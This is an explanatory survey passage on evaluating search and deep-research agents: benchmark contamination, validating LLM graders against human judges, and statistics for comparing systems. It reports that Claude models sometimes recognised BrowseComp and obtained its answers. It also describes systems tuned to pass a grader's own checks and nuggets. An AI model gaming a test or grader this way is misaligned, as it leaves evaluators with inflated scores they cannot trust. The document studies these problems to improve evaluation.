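Researchers publish benchmarks on data-sharing sites, quote questions in papers and discuss them in posts, and an agent with web access can find these pages. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, divide such leaks into three types:

- **Benchmark metadata:** the search results include the address of a page about the benchmark, or of a site known to host test questions.
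- **Question context:** a page contains the question's wording or the article it came from, but not the answer.
- **Explicit answer:** a page contains both the question and the answer.

The study used medical questions, which exam-preparation sites copy widely. An agent called Tongyi Deep Research retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set, but only about 1% of those in MedXpertQA, which is newer and harder. When it found an explicit answer, it was right more than 95% of the time on most sets. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, also visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical test.

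The effect on overall scores is harder to measure. Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4% on a set of 149 biology and chemistry questions. The agent scored 24.8% on the whole set and 20.8% on the 77 questions for which its searches returned no benchmark-related address, a gap that matches the estimate. But the agent found an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could explain at most half of the gap. The rest may come from chance or differences in question difficulty.

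#### Tuning on test queries

Zendel and colleagues disclose that they trained the retriever for their TREC 2026 agents on searches for the official test narratives. They first ran two agents on all 119 narratives and recorded which passages the agents kept as evidence. They then trained the retriever to rank those passages higher, using searches from 95 narratives, and held out the other 24 to check it.

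The team had no access to relevance grades or nuggets, so the retriever could not learn the official answers. It could still learn which passages suit these narratives, an advantage it would not have with a new user's request. On the 24 held-out narratives, nDCG@10, the retrieval score over the first ten results, rose from 0.751 to 0.793, measured against the passages the agents chose rather than human grades. On 22 narratives from 2025, the score rose only from 0.713 to 0.720.

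The effect on the official results is therefore unknown and may be small. Zendel and colleagues caution that the check on held-out narratives does not establish how well the full system would perform independently. All their runs with semantic or hybrid search used this retriever, including brief-hybrid, which tied for the track's highest score on the human rubrics.

### Corrected scores for Claude

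In March 2026, Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a better detection system had flagged 11 of the 1,266 answers from a team of agents because the agents had reached them in unintended ways. In a separate post, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes recognised the test and obtained the test's answers.

Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran the 11 questions. The agents answered eight correctly and three incorrectly, which lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%. For a single agent, the new system flagged three answers that the old one had missed. Anthropic marked these wrong without rerunning the questions, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

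Rerunning the questions is fairer than marking them wrong, because an agent that found a leaked answer might have solved the question without it. If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong, the multi-agent score would have been 85.94%.

Anthropic made similar corrections for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With several agents, the model answered five of 11 flagged questions correctly when Anthropic reran them, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. With one agent, nine newly flagged answers lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%.

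None of these corrections changes the overall assessment of how well the models search. But the best single-agent scores on BrowseComp are now within about a point of one another, so a correction of 0.7 points could change their order. The corrections cover only the leaks Anthropic detected, and its first detection system missed several.

### Defences and their limits

| Defence | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent |
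|---|---|---|
| Blocked sites | Reading known pages with test answers | Leaks on unlisted pages; answers from memory |
| Fixed corpus | Finding leaks posted after the corpus was complete | Leaks already in the corpus; answers from memory |
| Fresh questions | Most answers from memory | Leaks after the questions come out |
| Date filter on searches | Finding pages dated after the test came out | Leaks on pages with wrong or missing dates; answers from memory |
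| Unpublished answers | Copying or memorising the official answers | Tuning on the queries, if those are public |

**Blocked sites.** Pang and colleagues blocked web addresses that contained a benchmark's name or belonged to sites known to host its data, and filtered searches and results in the same way. They also restricted access to files on the computer running the test. The table shows the effect on five open agents, apparently on BrowseComp. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent had looked for benchmark material and an LLM judge confirmed that the content closely matched the question.

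| Agent | Attempts with a leak | Accuracy on those attempts, before → after blocking | Overall accuracy, before → after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% → 46.5% | 63.4% → 58.3% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% → 62.2% | 68.6% → 65.9% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% → 75.4% | 70.2% → 69.6% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% → 76.2% | 64.2% → 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% → 51.9% | 71.3% → 70.8% |

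The overall loss is roughly the share of attempts with a leak multiplied by the fall in accuracy on those attempts. For Agents-A1, that is 0.112 × 45.1 = 5.1 points. The number of leaks alone is a poor guide to how much a score is inflated. Apodex-mini leaked more often than DeepSeek-V4-Flash but lost fewer points, because it could solve most of the affected questions without the leak.

Blocking dropped Agents-A1 below Pang and colleagues' own agent, which scored 61.6%. They have an interest in that result, but the method is reasonable.

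A list of blocked sites can't cover every forum or question bank, so testers also need to read the agents' logs. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Anthropic used a blocklist and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review every transcript, and staff checked the cases it flagged. Automatic review also misses some leaks; the judge used by Wang, Zhang and colleagues found 83.3% of the explicit answer leaks that human reviewers labeled in one medical set.

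**Fixed corpora.** A corpus that predates the test can't contain pages that quote it, but one the testers collect later can, unless they remove those pages. With either kind, the model may still answer from memory.

**Fresh questions.** *LiveBrowseComp* builds its questions from dated records of news, films, video games, software flaws, sports matches and earthquakes, leaving out widely reported events. Reviewers then looked for older pages that could replace the recent evidence. They discarded a question if all of its recent evidence could be replaced, because a model could have learned the answer in training. This process takes a lot of human work, and the questions start to age as soon as they are public.

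*EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing and checking of questions so that old ones can be replaced cheaply. One agent searches the web for new facts and writes questions, another checks the sources and removes widely known facts, and a third looks for shortcuts in the reasoning. The first set has 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese, with answers that depend on information from 2026. Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 84.3% on BrowseComp, scored 46.2% on this set with tools and 9.0% without them.

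Writing questions automatically lowers their quality. People checked 400 of the questions, and 12.2% failed at least one check, usually because the evidence contained an error or the question was ambiguous. *EvoBrowseComp* may therefore mark some answers wrong because of a flawed question. Replacing the questions also makes it hard to compare scores over time, because a new set may be easier or harder than the last. A test may also not be renewed as planned. DeepScholar-Bench's download page still offers only its first set.

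**Date filters.** A tester can limit an agent's searches to pages from before the benchmark's release. DeepScholar-Bench's date limit works well because arXiv records when each paper arrived. Dates on ordinary web pages are less reliable, because a site may add new text to an old page without changing its date. A filter also removes legitimate recent sources, so it does not suit questions about current events.

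**Unpublished answers.** TREC gives teams the narratives but withholds the nuggets and grades until they have submitted their runs. This protects the answers, but teams can still tune a system on the queries, as Zendel and colleagues showed with the retriever they trained. An organiser can prevent this by keeping the queries secret too and running each system itself, but outsiders then can't check whether the questions are sound. Even then, the queries aren't fully secret if an agent uses a commercial model or search engine, because it sends at least part of each question to another company.

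## Testing automated graders against human judges

Language models assign many of the nugget, rubric and citation scores in these benchmarks because human assessment is slow and expensive. In TREC 2024, an assessor needed about an hour just to edit the nuggets for one query. A tester who relies on a model has to check that the model's scores lead to the same conclusions as human scores would.

### How the comparison works

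People and the automated grader score the same answers separately. The tester then compares their rankings of the systems, their rankings of the answers to each query, and their individual labels, such as whether an answer states a nugget. A grader can agree well with people on the ranking of systems but poorly on the other two.

Suppose three systems answer three narratives. Each cell gives the human score first and the model's score second.

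| | Narrative 1 | Narrative 2 | Narrative 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.5 / 0.8 | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.47 / 0.70 |
| System B | 0.4 / 0.7 | 0.3 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.40 / 0.53 |
| System C | 0.2 / 0.3 | 0.4 / 0.3 | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.23 / 0.37 |

Both sets of averages rank A first, B second and C third, so Kendall's tau is 1. The rankings agree less on single narratives, where the model makes errors that cancel out in the averages. It reverses one of the three pairs on narrative 1 and one on narrative 2, for a tau of 0.33 each, and two on narrative 3, for a tau of −0.33. The average of these three values is 0.11.

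The model's averages are also 0.13 to 0.23 too high. This grader could help a developer choose among the three systems, but a user could not rely on it to identify the best answer to a single question or to check whether a system has reached a score of 0.5.

### TREC's automatic and human scores

Pradeep and colleagues found the same pattern in TREC 2024. They compared two evaluations of 45 runs on 21 queries, one fully automatic and one in which NIST assessors edited the nuggets and marked the answers. If there are no ties, the share of pairs of runs that the two evaluations rank in opposite order is (1 − tau) / 2, where tau is Kendall's rank correlation.

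| What is ranked | Kendall's tau | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Runs, by average score | 0.783 | 11% |
| Runs on each query, averaged over queries | 0.518 | 24% |
| All answers to all queries together | 0.324 | 34% |

The last value is probably the lowest because it also compares answers to different queries, and some nugget lists are harder to cover than others.

The sample answer about African rulers and the triangle trade illustrates the disagreement. The automatic evaluation credited it with fully stating four of nine vital nuggets, a score of 0.44. An assessor using the edited list credited it with one of six, or 0.17. According to the answer, rulers took captives to the coast, where Europeans bought them. The model counted this as stating that rulers transported captives to coastal slave forts, but the assessor did not. The model was stricter about the exchange of slaves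 for firearms, giving only partial credit where the assessor gave full credit for nearly the same fact.

In 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues compared four settings, with language models taking over one more step in each. The table gives strict vital recall on 22 narratives.

| Run | People mark edited nuggets | GPT-4.1 marks the same nuggets | Models also write the nuggets | Models also grade the documents |
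|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| combined | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| genSubQ_merge | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| no-llm-refined | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Average of all 20 hand-marked runs | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

The same answers from LAS-agentic-RAG-agent, North Carolina State University's search agent, scored between 0.37 and 0.53 depending on the grading setting. The fully automatic score, 0.41, is the closest to the human score, but that doesn't make this setting the most accurate, because two errors seem to offset each other. GPT-4.1's lenient marking raises scores, while the documents that models judge relevant seem to lower them by producing nuggets that the answers cover less well. Subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct the scores, since automatic marking alone added 0.13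 for this agent but only 0.03 for genSubQ_merge.

Human and automated grading agreed more closely on the rankings. Tau, adjusted for ties and calculated from the rounded scores of the 20 runs, is 0.84 between human marking and GPT-4.1's marking of the same nuggets. It is 0.78 when models also write the nuggets, and 0.82 when everything is automatic. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026) cites similar values for 2024: 0.727 to 0.901 for nuggets, depending on the human process used for comparison, and about 0.8 for citation support.

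These values depend heavily on the easy comparisons between strong and weak runs. Among the six runs that people scored highest in 2025, tau is only 0.41, −0.15 and 0.23 in the three settings. The human ranking of those six is uncertain too, because their scores all lie between 0.30 and 0.39 and there are only 22 narratives. Automatic nugget scores can separate a good system from a poor one, but there is little evidence that they can rank the best systems correctly.

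On citation support, GPT-OSS 120B's more lenient grading gave LAS-agentic-RAG-agent a weighted recall of 0.58, compared with 0.37 from the assessors.

### Agreement on single labels

The simplest measure of agreement on labels is the share on which the model and a person agree. It can be misleading because two graders will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

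A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

In TREC 2025's relevance-judgment task, systems graded segments from 0 to 4, and the best runs matched the assessors' grades on 30–34% of them. The top run, which used GPT-OSS 120B, matched 34% and had a kappa of 0.21. Another run matched 32% but had a kappa of 0.00, a result a grader can get by giving every segment the same grade.

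Human and automatic grades agreed poorly, but they produced similar rankings of the search systems. The run from Tokyo and Hitotsubashi came first under both, with an nDCG@30 of 0.69 under human grades and 0.68 under automatic ones, and BM25 was near the bottom both times, with 0.35 and 0.33. An exact match on a five-point scale is hard to achieve, but a grade that is off by one changes nDCG only slightly, and many such errors cancel out over a whole run.

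#### When one label is very common

In TREC's 2025 DRAGUN track, systems wrote 250-word reports meant to help readers judge how far to trust a news article. Assessors used the open web to research 30 articles, wrote rubrics with a total of 551 short answers, and marked whether each report supported, partly supported, contradicted or omitted each answer. Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-OSS 120B mark the reports in the same way, giving it two labelled reports per article as examples.

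The model ranked 26 runs much as the assessors had, with a tau of 0.872, and gave the same label in 86.7% of cases. But the reports omitted 86.4% of the rubric answers, so a grader that marked every answer as omitted would have agreed with the assessors almost as often. The model still did considerably better than such a grader, with a kappa of 0.50 rather than 0.

Zhang and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, another correction for chance, because kappa can be low when one label dominates. The model's AC1 was 0.85, but a grader that always chooses "omitted" would score about 0.86, so AC1 can't show here that a model recognises the facts in a report. A tester should compare any agreement figure with the score from always choosing the most common label.

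In the same track's second task, systems wrote ten questions that a careful reader should ask about the article. The model ranked 33 runs less accurately on this task (tau 0.678), although its label agreement (82.1%, kappa 0.47) was close to that for reports. Rankings can therefore differ considerably in accuracy even when label agreement is similar.

#### DeepScholar-Bench's human check

Patel and colleagues compared DeepScholar-Bench's automated judges with 11 human annotators. The judges agreed with the annotators on 71% of comparisons of organisation, 83% of nugget labels and 66% of labels for the importance of references.

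The first and last of these are choices between two options. If both options are equally common, chance agreement is 50% and the kappas are 0.42 and 0.32. If one option is more common, the kappas are lower. This is a concern for organisation, because the judge preferred the best systems' text to the human-written section about 85% of the time. If the annotators did too, a judge that always chose the system's text would also often agree with them.

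Whether the sample is large enough depends on the number of independent labels. The 95% margin of error for an agreement rate p from n labels is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 100 labels, an agreement of 66% has a margin of 9 points, so the true rate could be from 57% to 75%. That would show that the judge does better than chance, but not that it is accurate. The margin is wider if each annotator gave several labels, because one person's habits affect all the labels they give. Eleven people are also too few to represent the many research fields in the later dataset.

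Interpreting the percentages also requires a human baseline, which is how often two experts agree with each other. A judge at 66% is nearly as good as a person if two experts agree on the importance of only 70% of references, but poor if they agree on 90%. In the 70% case, the question itself is hard to answer consistently.

The check therefore supports only the claim that the judges' labels carry some information about human opinion. It gives little support for ranking systems by small differences. A system has to find an exemplar's important references, which number 11.5 on average. If people reject a third of the "important" labels, they would call about four of those references replaceable. Agreement on labels also can't establish that the benchmark ranks systems correctly, which requires people to score the output of several systems.

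### Changing the judge or its instructions

An automated grader's verdict may depend on the model used. Before submitting to TREC 2026, Zendel and colleagues had three models compare their system's answers with the organisers' baseline on 20 topics. Their system won 17.5% of the comparisons judged by GPT-5.6 Sol, 25.0% of those judged by GPT-5.6 Terra and 45.0% of those judged by GPT-5.6 Luna. If a tie counts as half a win, the lowest and highest rates equal 3.5 and 9 wins out of 20. Some of the judges were also more independent of the systems they compared than others.

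The order of the answers also affected the judge's choices. When the judge compared two of the team's agents, sol-research-first won 37.7% of the decided comparisons in which its answer came first and 76.7% of those in which it came second. Running every comparison in both orders, as DeepScholar-Bench does, reduces this bias.

The automated judge and the official coverage scores sometimes ranked systems in opposite orders. When each was compared with the organisers' baseline on all 119 narratives, sol-default won 107 times and facets only 13 times. But facets covered 83.1% of the vital items in NIST's human-written rubrics, while sol-default covered 79.0%. The judge and the rubrics may measure different qualities, so the disagreement doesn't show which was wrong.

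A judge may favour text from its own model. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested for this bias by comparing three judges on the same answers, which were based on sources containing a planted contradiction. This is the right design, since a model that wins more often under its own judge may simply write better answers. On answers that had avoided the false claim, the judge from the same model as the writer objected 4.3 percentage points less often than the other two. The paper attributes this gap to a mismatch between its labels and the judges' wider task, not to leniency towards the judge's own model.

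#### Human judges also disagree

Human preferences can change too. NIST assessors compared answers side by side in two batches. The batches included two agents from Zendel and colleagues: sol-research-first, which uses GPT-5.6 Sol, and owa-glm5, which uses the open model GLM-5. A Bradley–Terry model then rated each system's strength from its wins and losses.

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
|---|---|---|
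| Narratives | 17 | 25 |
| Instructions to assessors | Compare the answers as a whole | Write nuggets from documents first, then compare |
| Rating of owa-glm5 | 1212.8 | 1049.0 |
| Rating of sol-research-first | 1062.7 | 1124.7 |
| p-value for the difference by narrative | 0.006 | 0.110 |

In the first batch, assessors favoured owa-glm5 on 13 of 17 narratives, although it covered slightly fewer vital rubric items (0.853 compared with 0.892). Their preference reversed in the second batch. Writing nuggets first may plausibly have made the assessors value completeness more, but the narratives changed along with the instructions, and the second difference could be chance. The second batch also included the narrative on AI in hiring, where a software fault cut owa-glm5's report to one sentence and it lost all eight comparisons.

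The first result has no clear explanation either. The answers from owa-glm5 were easier to read, averaging 21.8 words per sentence compared with 34.9. But assessors did not favour it more strongly on narratives where the readability gap was larger. Zendel and colleagues therefore treat readability as only a possible cause.

Human judgements depend on what the judges are asked to do. A grader that agrees with assessors who count facts may disagree with assessors who choose the answer they would rather read. The human judges used to validate a grader need the same instructions as the grader, and those instructions should match what the benchmark is meant to measure.

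### Judging long reports

TREC answers are short enough for an LLM judge to process easily, but deep-research reports can be many times longer. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) introduces LongJudgeBench, which tests LLM judges on long texts. Its texts average about 9,250 tokens, compared with a few hundred in most earlier tests. They include research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, medical reviews and long chains of reasoning, all with judgements from human experts.

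The main measure is accuracy, usually the share of pairs for which the automated judge prefers the same text as the experts. The researchers tested eight judges, each with four sets of instructions. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with reference material, reached 67.4%. The average was 56.4%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing on pairs without ties.

A rubric helped the judges grade research reports, but it helped much more on one set than on the other. The figures below are averages over the eight judges.

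| Extra material for the judge | 200 Chinese reports from DeepResearch Bench | 640 newer reports in Chinese and English | All datasets except creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 41.8% | 52.6% |
| Rubric | 70.8% | 47.9% | 55.4% |
| Reference material | 62.7% | 42.1% | 58.7% |
| Both | 70.3% | 46.6% | 57.9% |

The newer reports keep their tables, figures and layout, which may make them harder to judge. Some of the accuracies below 50% have causes other than poor judgement. The researchers counted a pair as wrong if only the judge or only the experts called it a tie, if the text exceeded the judge's input limit, or if the judge refused to answer.

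Two of the errors show how a long report can mislead a judge. In one, a user asked how to simulate an electric field in the chemistry program Gaussian when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens but spent only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. In the other, a user asked about a technology called Streamable HTTP, and the report mostly described a different streaming method from the same company. Qwen3-Max treated the two as the same and gave the report 8.85, while the human score was 5.37.

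Accuracy fell with length on three of the six datasets but not on the others, so length alone does not explain the errors. Order effects varied widely among judges. When the researchers swapped the order of the two texts in creative-writing pairs, GPT-4o-mini's second verdict contradicted its first 78.7% of the time, compared with 10.6% for Kimi K2.6.

The judges in this study are older than GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored TREC's 2026 answers, and newer models may do better. The results are compatible with the high tau values from TREC because accuracy here is mostly measured on single pairs of texts, whereas TREC averages each system's scores over about 20 queries. But anyone who uses a judge to choose between two individual reports should expect many wrong choices.

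### Systems built around the grader

All these checks assume that the systems being tested were developed independently of the grader. The evaluation becomes circular when a system uses the same method, prompts or nuggets as the grader. The system's output then suits the grader, so its score can rise without an equal improvement for readers.

*Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes Crucible, a system from the Human Language Technology Center of Excellence that writes its own list of nuggets, finds a passage for each one, turns the passage into a sentence and cites the source. This is a sensible way to write a report, but it is also very close to how a nugget grader works.

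Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, used Crucible to measure how much a system could gain from knowing the grader's secrets. They chose 19 report requests for which people had written all the nuggets without a language model. The grader, Auto-ARGUE, uses a language model to match nuggets and check citations. They changed Crucible in two ways:

- **Known prompts:** Crucible ran the grader's own checks on its draft and deleted sentences that failed. Deleting unsupported citations this way raised the measured citation support by 18–20%.
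- **Known nuggets:** Crucible received the grader's nuggets in place of its own. This raised nugget recall by 44–59%.

With both changes, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on nugget recall, citation support and two other measures. The researchers don't regard these scores as real achievements. When they compared one such report with an ordinary Crucible report, they couldn't agree on which had more relevant facts, although one of them found the citations in the altered version more trustworthy.

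At TREC 2025, human assessors found clear differences among three versions of Crucible that an automatic grader, Auto-ARGUE, scored almost identically. *HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025* (Dietz, Li and colleagues) describes the three versions, which all filtered their sentences with Auto-ARGUE's citation check. On the RAGTIME track, where Auto-ARGUE also did the grading, all three scored between 0.91 and 0.92 for citation support, while a version without the filter scored 0.78. On the TREC RAG track, NIST assessors graded the three filtered versions by hand and gave them weighted precisions of 0.59, 0.69 and 0.80. The tracks use different documents and scoring rules, so the score levels can't be compared between them.

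Circularity can also make a well-tested grader unreliable, when systems use the grader's own judgments to produce their results. Dietz and colleagues cite a study of UMBRELA, a program that uses a language model to grade the relevance of documents. Its ranking of 60 systems had a tau of 0.89 with the human ranking. When the systems used UMBRELA's grades to reorder their results, tau fell to 0.63, and to 0.38 among the top ten. Human assessors found that the reordering did improve the results, so banning such methods would exclude useful techniques, but UMBRELA could no longer measure the improvement accurately.

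A system may not need any leaked information. *Too Many Questions* (Dietz, Farzi et al., 2026) compared several ways of writing up to 20 nuggets per topic and checked the resulting system rankings against NIST's. One method gave the model only the query, with no documents or answers. Its nuggets ranked systems surprisingly well on TREC RAG and RAGTIME, but not on DRAGUN, where assessors had built the rubrics from their own web research.

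The paper suggests that the first two tests may be too easy for modern models, or that their organisers used language models to prepare the topics. If a model can guess from the query what a grader will look for, so can a system being tested. Human research that goes beyond the obvious parts of a request makes guessing harder.

Benchmark organisers can reduce circularity by keeping prompts and nuggets secret, although outsiders then can't reproduce the scores. Organisers can also grade with a model that the systems being tested don't use.

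### A procedure for checking a grader

A tester who wants to use an automated grader can check it in five steps.

1. **Choose the answers.** Eight systems on the same 30 queries give 240 answers, a reasonable minimum for ranking systems that differ clearly. The systems should include several strong ones and, if possible, one that uses a language model to check its own output.
2. **Label them.** People mark all 240 answers without seeing the model's labels. A second person marks about 60 of them, so that the tester knows how often two people agree.
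3. **Run the grader.** It should use the same instructions and nuggets as the people, and judge every side-by-side comparison in both orders.
4. **Calculate agreement.** The right statistic depends on how the tester plans to use the grader, as the next table shows.
5. **Estimate the uncertainty.** The tester draws 30 queries at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and recalculates the statistic. After 1,000 such draws, the middle 95% of the results give a plausible range.

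| Planned use | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Rank systems | Kendall's tau between average scores, for all systems and for the best half |
| Compare answers to one query | Kendall's tau for each query, averaged over queries |
| Rely on single labels | Cohen's kappa, next to the kappa between two people |
| Report the score itself | Difference between the automatic and human averages for each system |

Separating systems with close scores takes more queries. If the difference between two systems' scores has a standard deviation of 0.25 across queries, the 95% margin of error for their average difference over n queries is 1.96 × 0.25 / √n, which is 0.09 for 30 queries and 0.05 for 100. Adding nuggets to the same 30 answers helps much less, because the labels for one answer tend to be right or wrong together.

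No single cut-off suits every purpose, but a tau below 0.8 means that the grader reverses more than one pair in ten. A tester should not rely on the grader's results in any of these cases:

- Its kappa is close to zero, or well below the kappa between two people.
- Its tau is high for all systems but low for the best ones, and the tester wants to choose among the best.
- A different judge model, or a different order of answers, changes which system wins.
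- A system under test uses the grader's model, prompts or nuggets, and the check included no system of that kind.
- The new answers are much longer than those in the check, or the new score measures something else. In *Too Many Questions*, a nugget grader with a tau of 0.70 for nugget coverage had a tau of −0.01 for citation support.

If the grader fails only on close comparisons, people can judge those and leave the rest to the model.

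## Running a comparison and reading the scores

Published scores often come from different search tools, budgets and judges, so anyone choosing between two search agents may have to compare them directly. Suppose a players' union wants an agent to brief its lawyers on athletes' pay. It can run a fair comparison in five steps:

1. **Name the ability.** The lawyers need the main facts on a subject, with citations they can rely on. They rarely need one obscure fact.
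2. **Choose a format that can show it.** Narratives scored by nuggets, with a separate check of citation support, suit the union. BrowseComp questions don't.
3. **Fix the conditions.** Both agents get the same queries, tools, search budget and number of attempts.
4. **Run both agents on every query.** If they search the live web, they should run in the same few days.
5. **Inspect the failures.** The union reads a sample of answers alongside the search logs to find out what went wrong.

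Before the first run, the union should also decide how large a difference would change its choice. Otherwise it may treat any lead as decisive.

### Which format shows which ability

| Ability | Suitable test | Scores to read | What can distort them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an obscure fact | Single-answer questions | Accuracy with search, next to accuracy without it | Answers from memory or leaked pages |
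| Covering a subject | Narratives with nuggets or a rubric | Vital facts in the retrieved documents, then in the answer | The model that writes the answer; its length |
| Choosing important sources | Related-work sections | Reference coverage | Good sources that the human authors left out |
| Citing correctly | Any cited answer | Support per citation and support per sentence | Vague sentences, which are easy to support |
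| Knowing when to stop | Questions that ask for a complete list | Precision and recall, separately, at several search limits | Padded lists; the search limit itself |

The answer alone doesn't reliably show whether an agent stopped searching at the right point, because an agent that stops too early may still guess correctly. If the corpus is fixed and the supporting documents are labelled, the tester can check the log to see when the agent had found all the evidence. If it needed 12 searches, stopping after the 14th would be sensible, stopping after the 8th would be too early, and continuing to the 60th would waste money.

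### Fixing the conditions

The tester should record the model version, the search engine, the amount of text each search returns, the search limit and the method for shortening a long history. Any of these can change the result, and changing the search engine alone can reverse a ranking.

A comparison also needs a fixed definition of "one attempt". MiroMind's *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) describes three research agents that can take up to 300 turns on a BrowseComp question. If an agent has no valid answer by then, it discards its work and starts again, up to five times. A single attempt can therefore take up to 1,800 turns, compared with 300 for an agent that has the same turn limit but can't restart.

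The strongest of the three, MiroThinker-H1, scored 88.2% on BrowseComp, ahead of the 85.9% that Google reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But H1 used four times its default amount of computation to get that score. With the default amount, it scored 85.9%, the same as Gemini. The comparison doesn't show which agent is better with the same amount of computation, because it doesn't include how much Gemini used.

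Equal search limits are best for comparing models. A buyer may prefer to run each product with its normal settings and compare cost and waiting time as well as quality. Either approach is fair if the tester chooses it in advance and reports it.

Tuning should use different queries from the final comparison. Zendel and colleagues split 30 development requests into two sets of 15 and used the first to choose settings. On that set, hybrid search, which merges keyword and semantic results, scored 2.333 out of 3, compared with 2.267 for offering the two kinds of search separately. On the second set, the scores were 2.333 and 2.133. This second comparison was useful because a lead as small as the first could easily have been the luckiest result among many settings.

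### How much of a difference could be chance

A different set of equally suitable queries would produce a slightly different score, a variation called sampling error. The formula for the margin of an agreement rate also works for a share of correct answers, with n as the number of questions. For a score of 84% on BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16 / 1,266) = 0.020, or 2 percentage points. For the same score on a sample of 100 questions, it would be 7 points.

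A nugget score is an average over narratives, so its margin depends on how much the score varies between them:

margin = 1.96 × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation between narratives. If s is 0.2, the margin for 22 narratives is 1.96 × 0.2 / √22 = 0.084, or about 8 points. A run with an average of 0.39 could have a true average from about 0.31 to 0.47.

The margin for the difference between two systems is larger if each answers its own set of queries. Two margins of 0.084 combine to √(0.084² + 0.084²) = 0.12. A lead of 0.10 over 22 narratives could then be due to chance.

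#### Comparing systems query by query

Much of the variation in scores comes from the queries, because some narratives are hard for every system. If both systems answer the same queries, the tester can subtract one score from the other on each query to remove the effect of this shared difficulty. The table shows invented scores for six narratives.

| Narrative | System A | System B | Difference |
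|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Standard deviation | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

Each system's scores vary widely from narrative to narrative, but the differences between the systems hardly vary. With so few narratives, 1.96 is too small a multiplier for the margin of error, and the t distribution gives the right one. The margin for the difference is then 0.03 if the tester compares the systems narrative by narrative and 0.26 without pairing, so only the paired comparison shows that A is better.

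Real systems are less consistent than this. The standard deviation of the differences is:

s_d = √(s_A² + s_B² − 2 × r × s_A × s_B)

The correlation r measures how closely the two systems' scores rise and fall together across narratives. If both standard deviations are 0.2 and r is 0.8, s_d is 0.13 and the margin over 22 narratives is 0.05, less than half the unpaired margin of 0.12. If r is zero, pairing does not reduce the margin.

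On single-answer questions, the difference between two systems' scores depends only on the questions that exactly one of them gets right. Suppose system A scores 84% and system B 82% on BrowseComp, with A alone right on 75 questions and B alone right on 50. The 95% margin of error for the difference is about 1.96 × √(75 + 50) / 1,266 = 1.7 points, slightly less than A's 2-point lead. Treating the two scores as independent would give a margin of 2.9 points, which is larger than the lead. Developers rarely publish results for each question, so outsiders usually can't make this paired comparison.

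Zendel and colleagues used a paired sign-flip test to compare human preferences for two of their agents. The test assumes that the agents are equally good, so each narrative's difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The tester flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. The invented table has 64 possible combinations of signs, and only two of them, all positive and all negative, give an average that far from zero, so the p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03.

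#### More systems, more queries and more attempts

Comparing many systems makes a false alarm more likely. Seven runs make 21 pairs, and with a 5% threshold about one pair would look different by chance even if all seven were equally good. Zendel and colleagues therefore used Tukey's test, which sets a stricter threshold for each pair to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. Their four leading agents ranged from 0.790 to 0.892 on the vital items in the human-written rubrics, but the test found no significant difference among them. With only 17 narratives, it could easily have missed a real gap of several points.

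A tester can estimate the necessary number of queries in advance. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the number is:

n = (2.8 × s_d / gap)²

With s_d at 0.13, detecting a gap of 0.05 takes about 53 narratives, and detecting a gap of 0.02 takes about 330. The players' union can probably run the smaller test. If it would need the larger one to separate two agents, it could reasonably choose the cheaper agent.

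Repeating each query reduces the variation between attempts but not the variation between queries. Suppose both kinds of variation have a standard deviation of 0.15. With 22 narratives, the margin of error for a system's average score is 0.089 with one attempt per narrative and 0.072 with three. Three attempts triple the cost, and spending the same money on single attempts at 66 different narratives would reduce the margin to 0.051. Repeated attempts make more sense when new queries are expensive to write, or when users need to know how consistent an agent is.

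These margins account only for random variation. A lenient judge, leaked answers or wrong reference answers can also bias a score, and adding more queries may not reduce that bias.

### Weighing cost against quality

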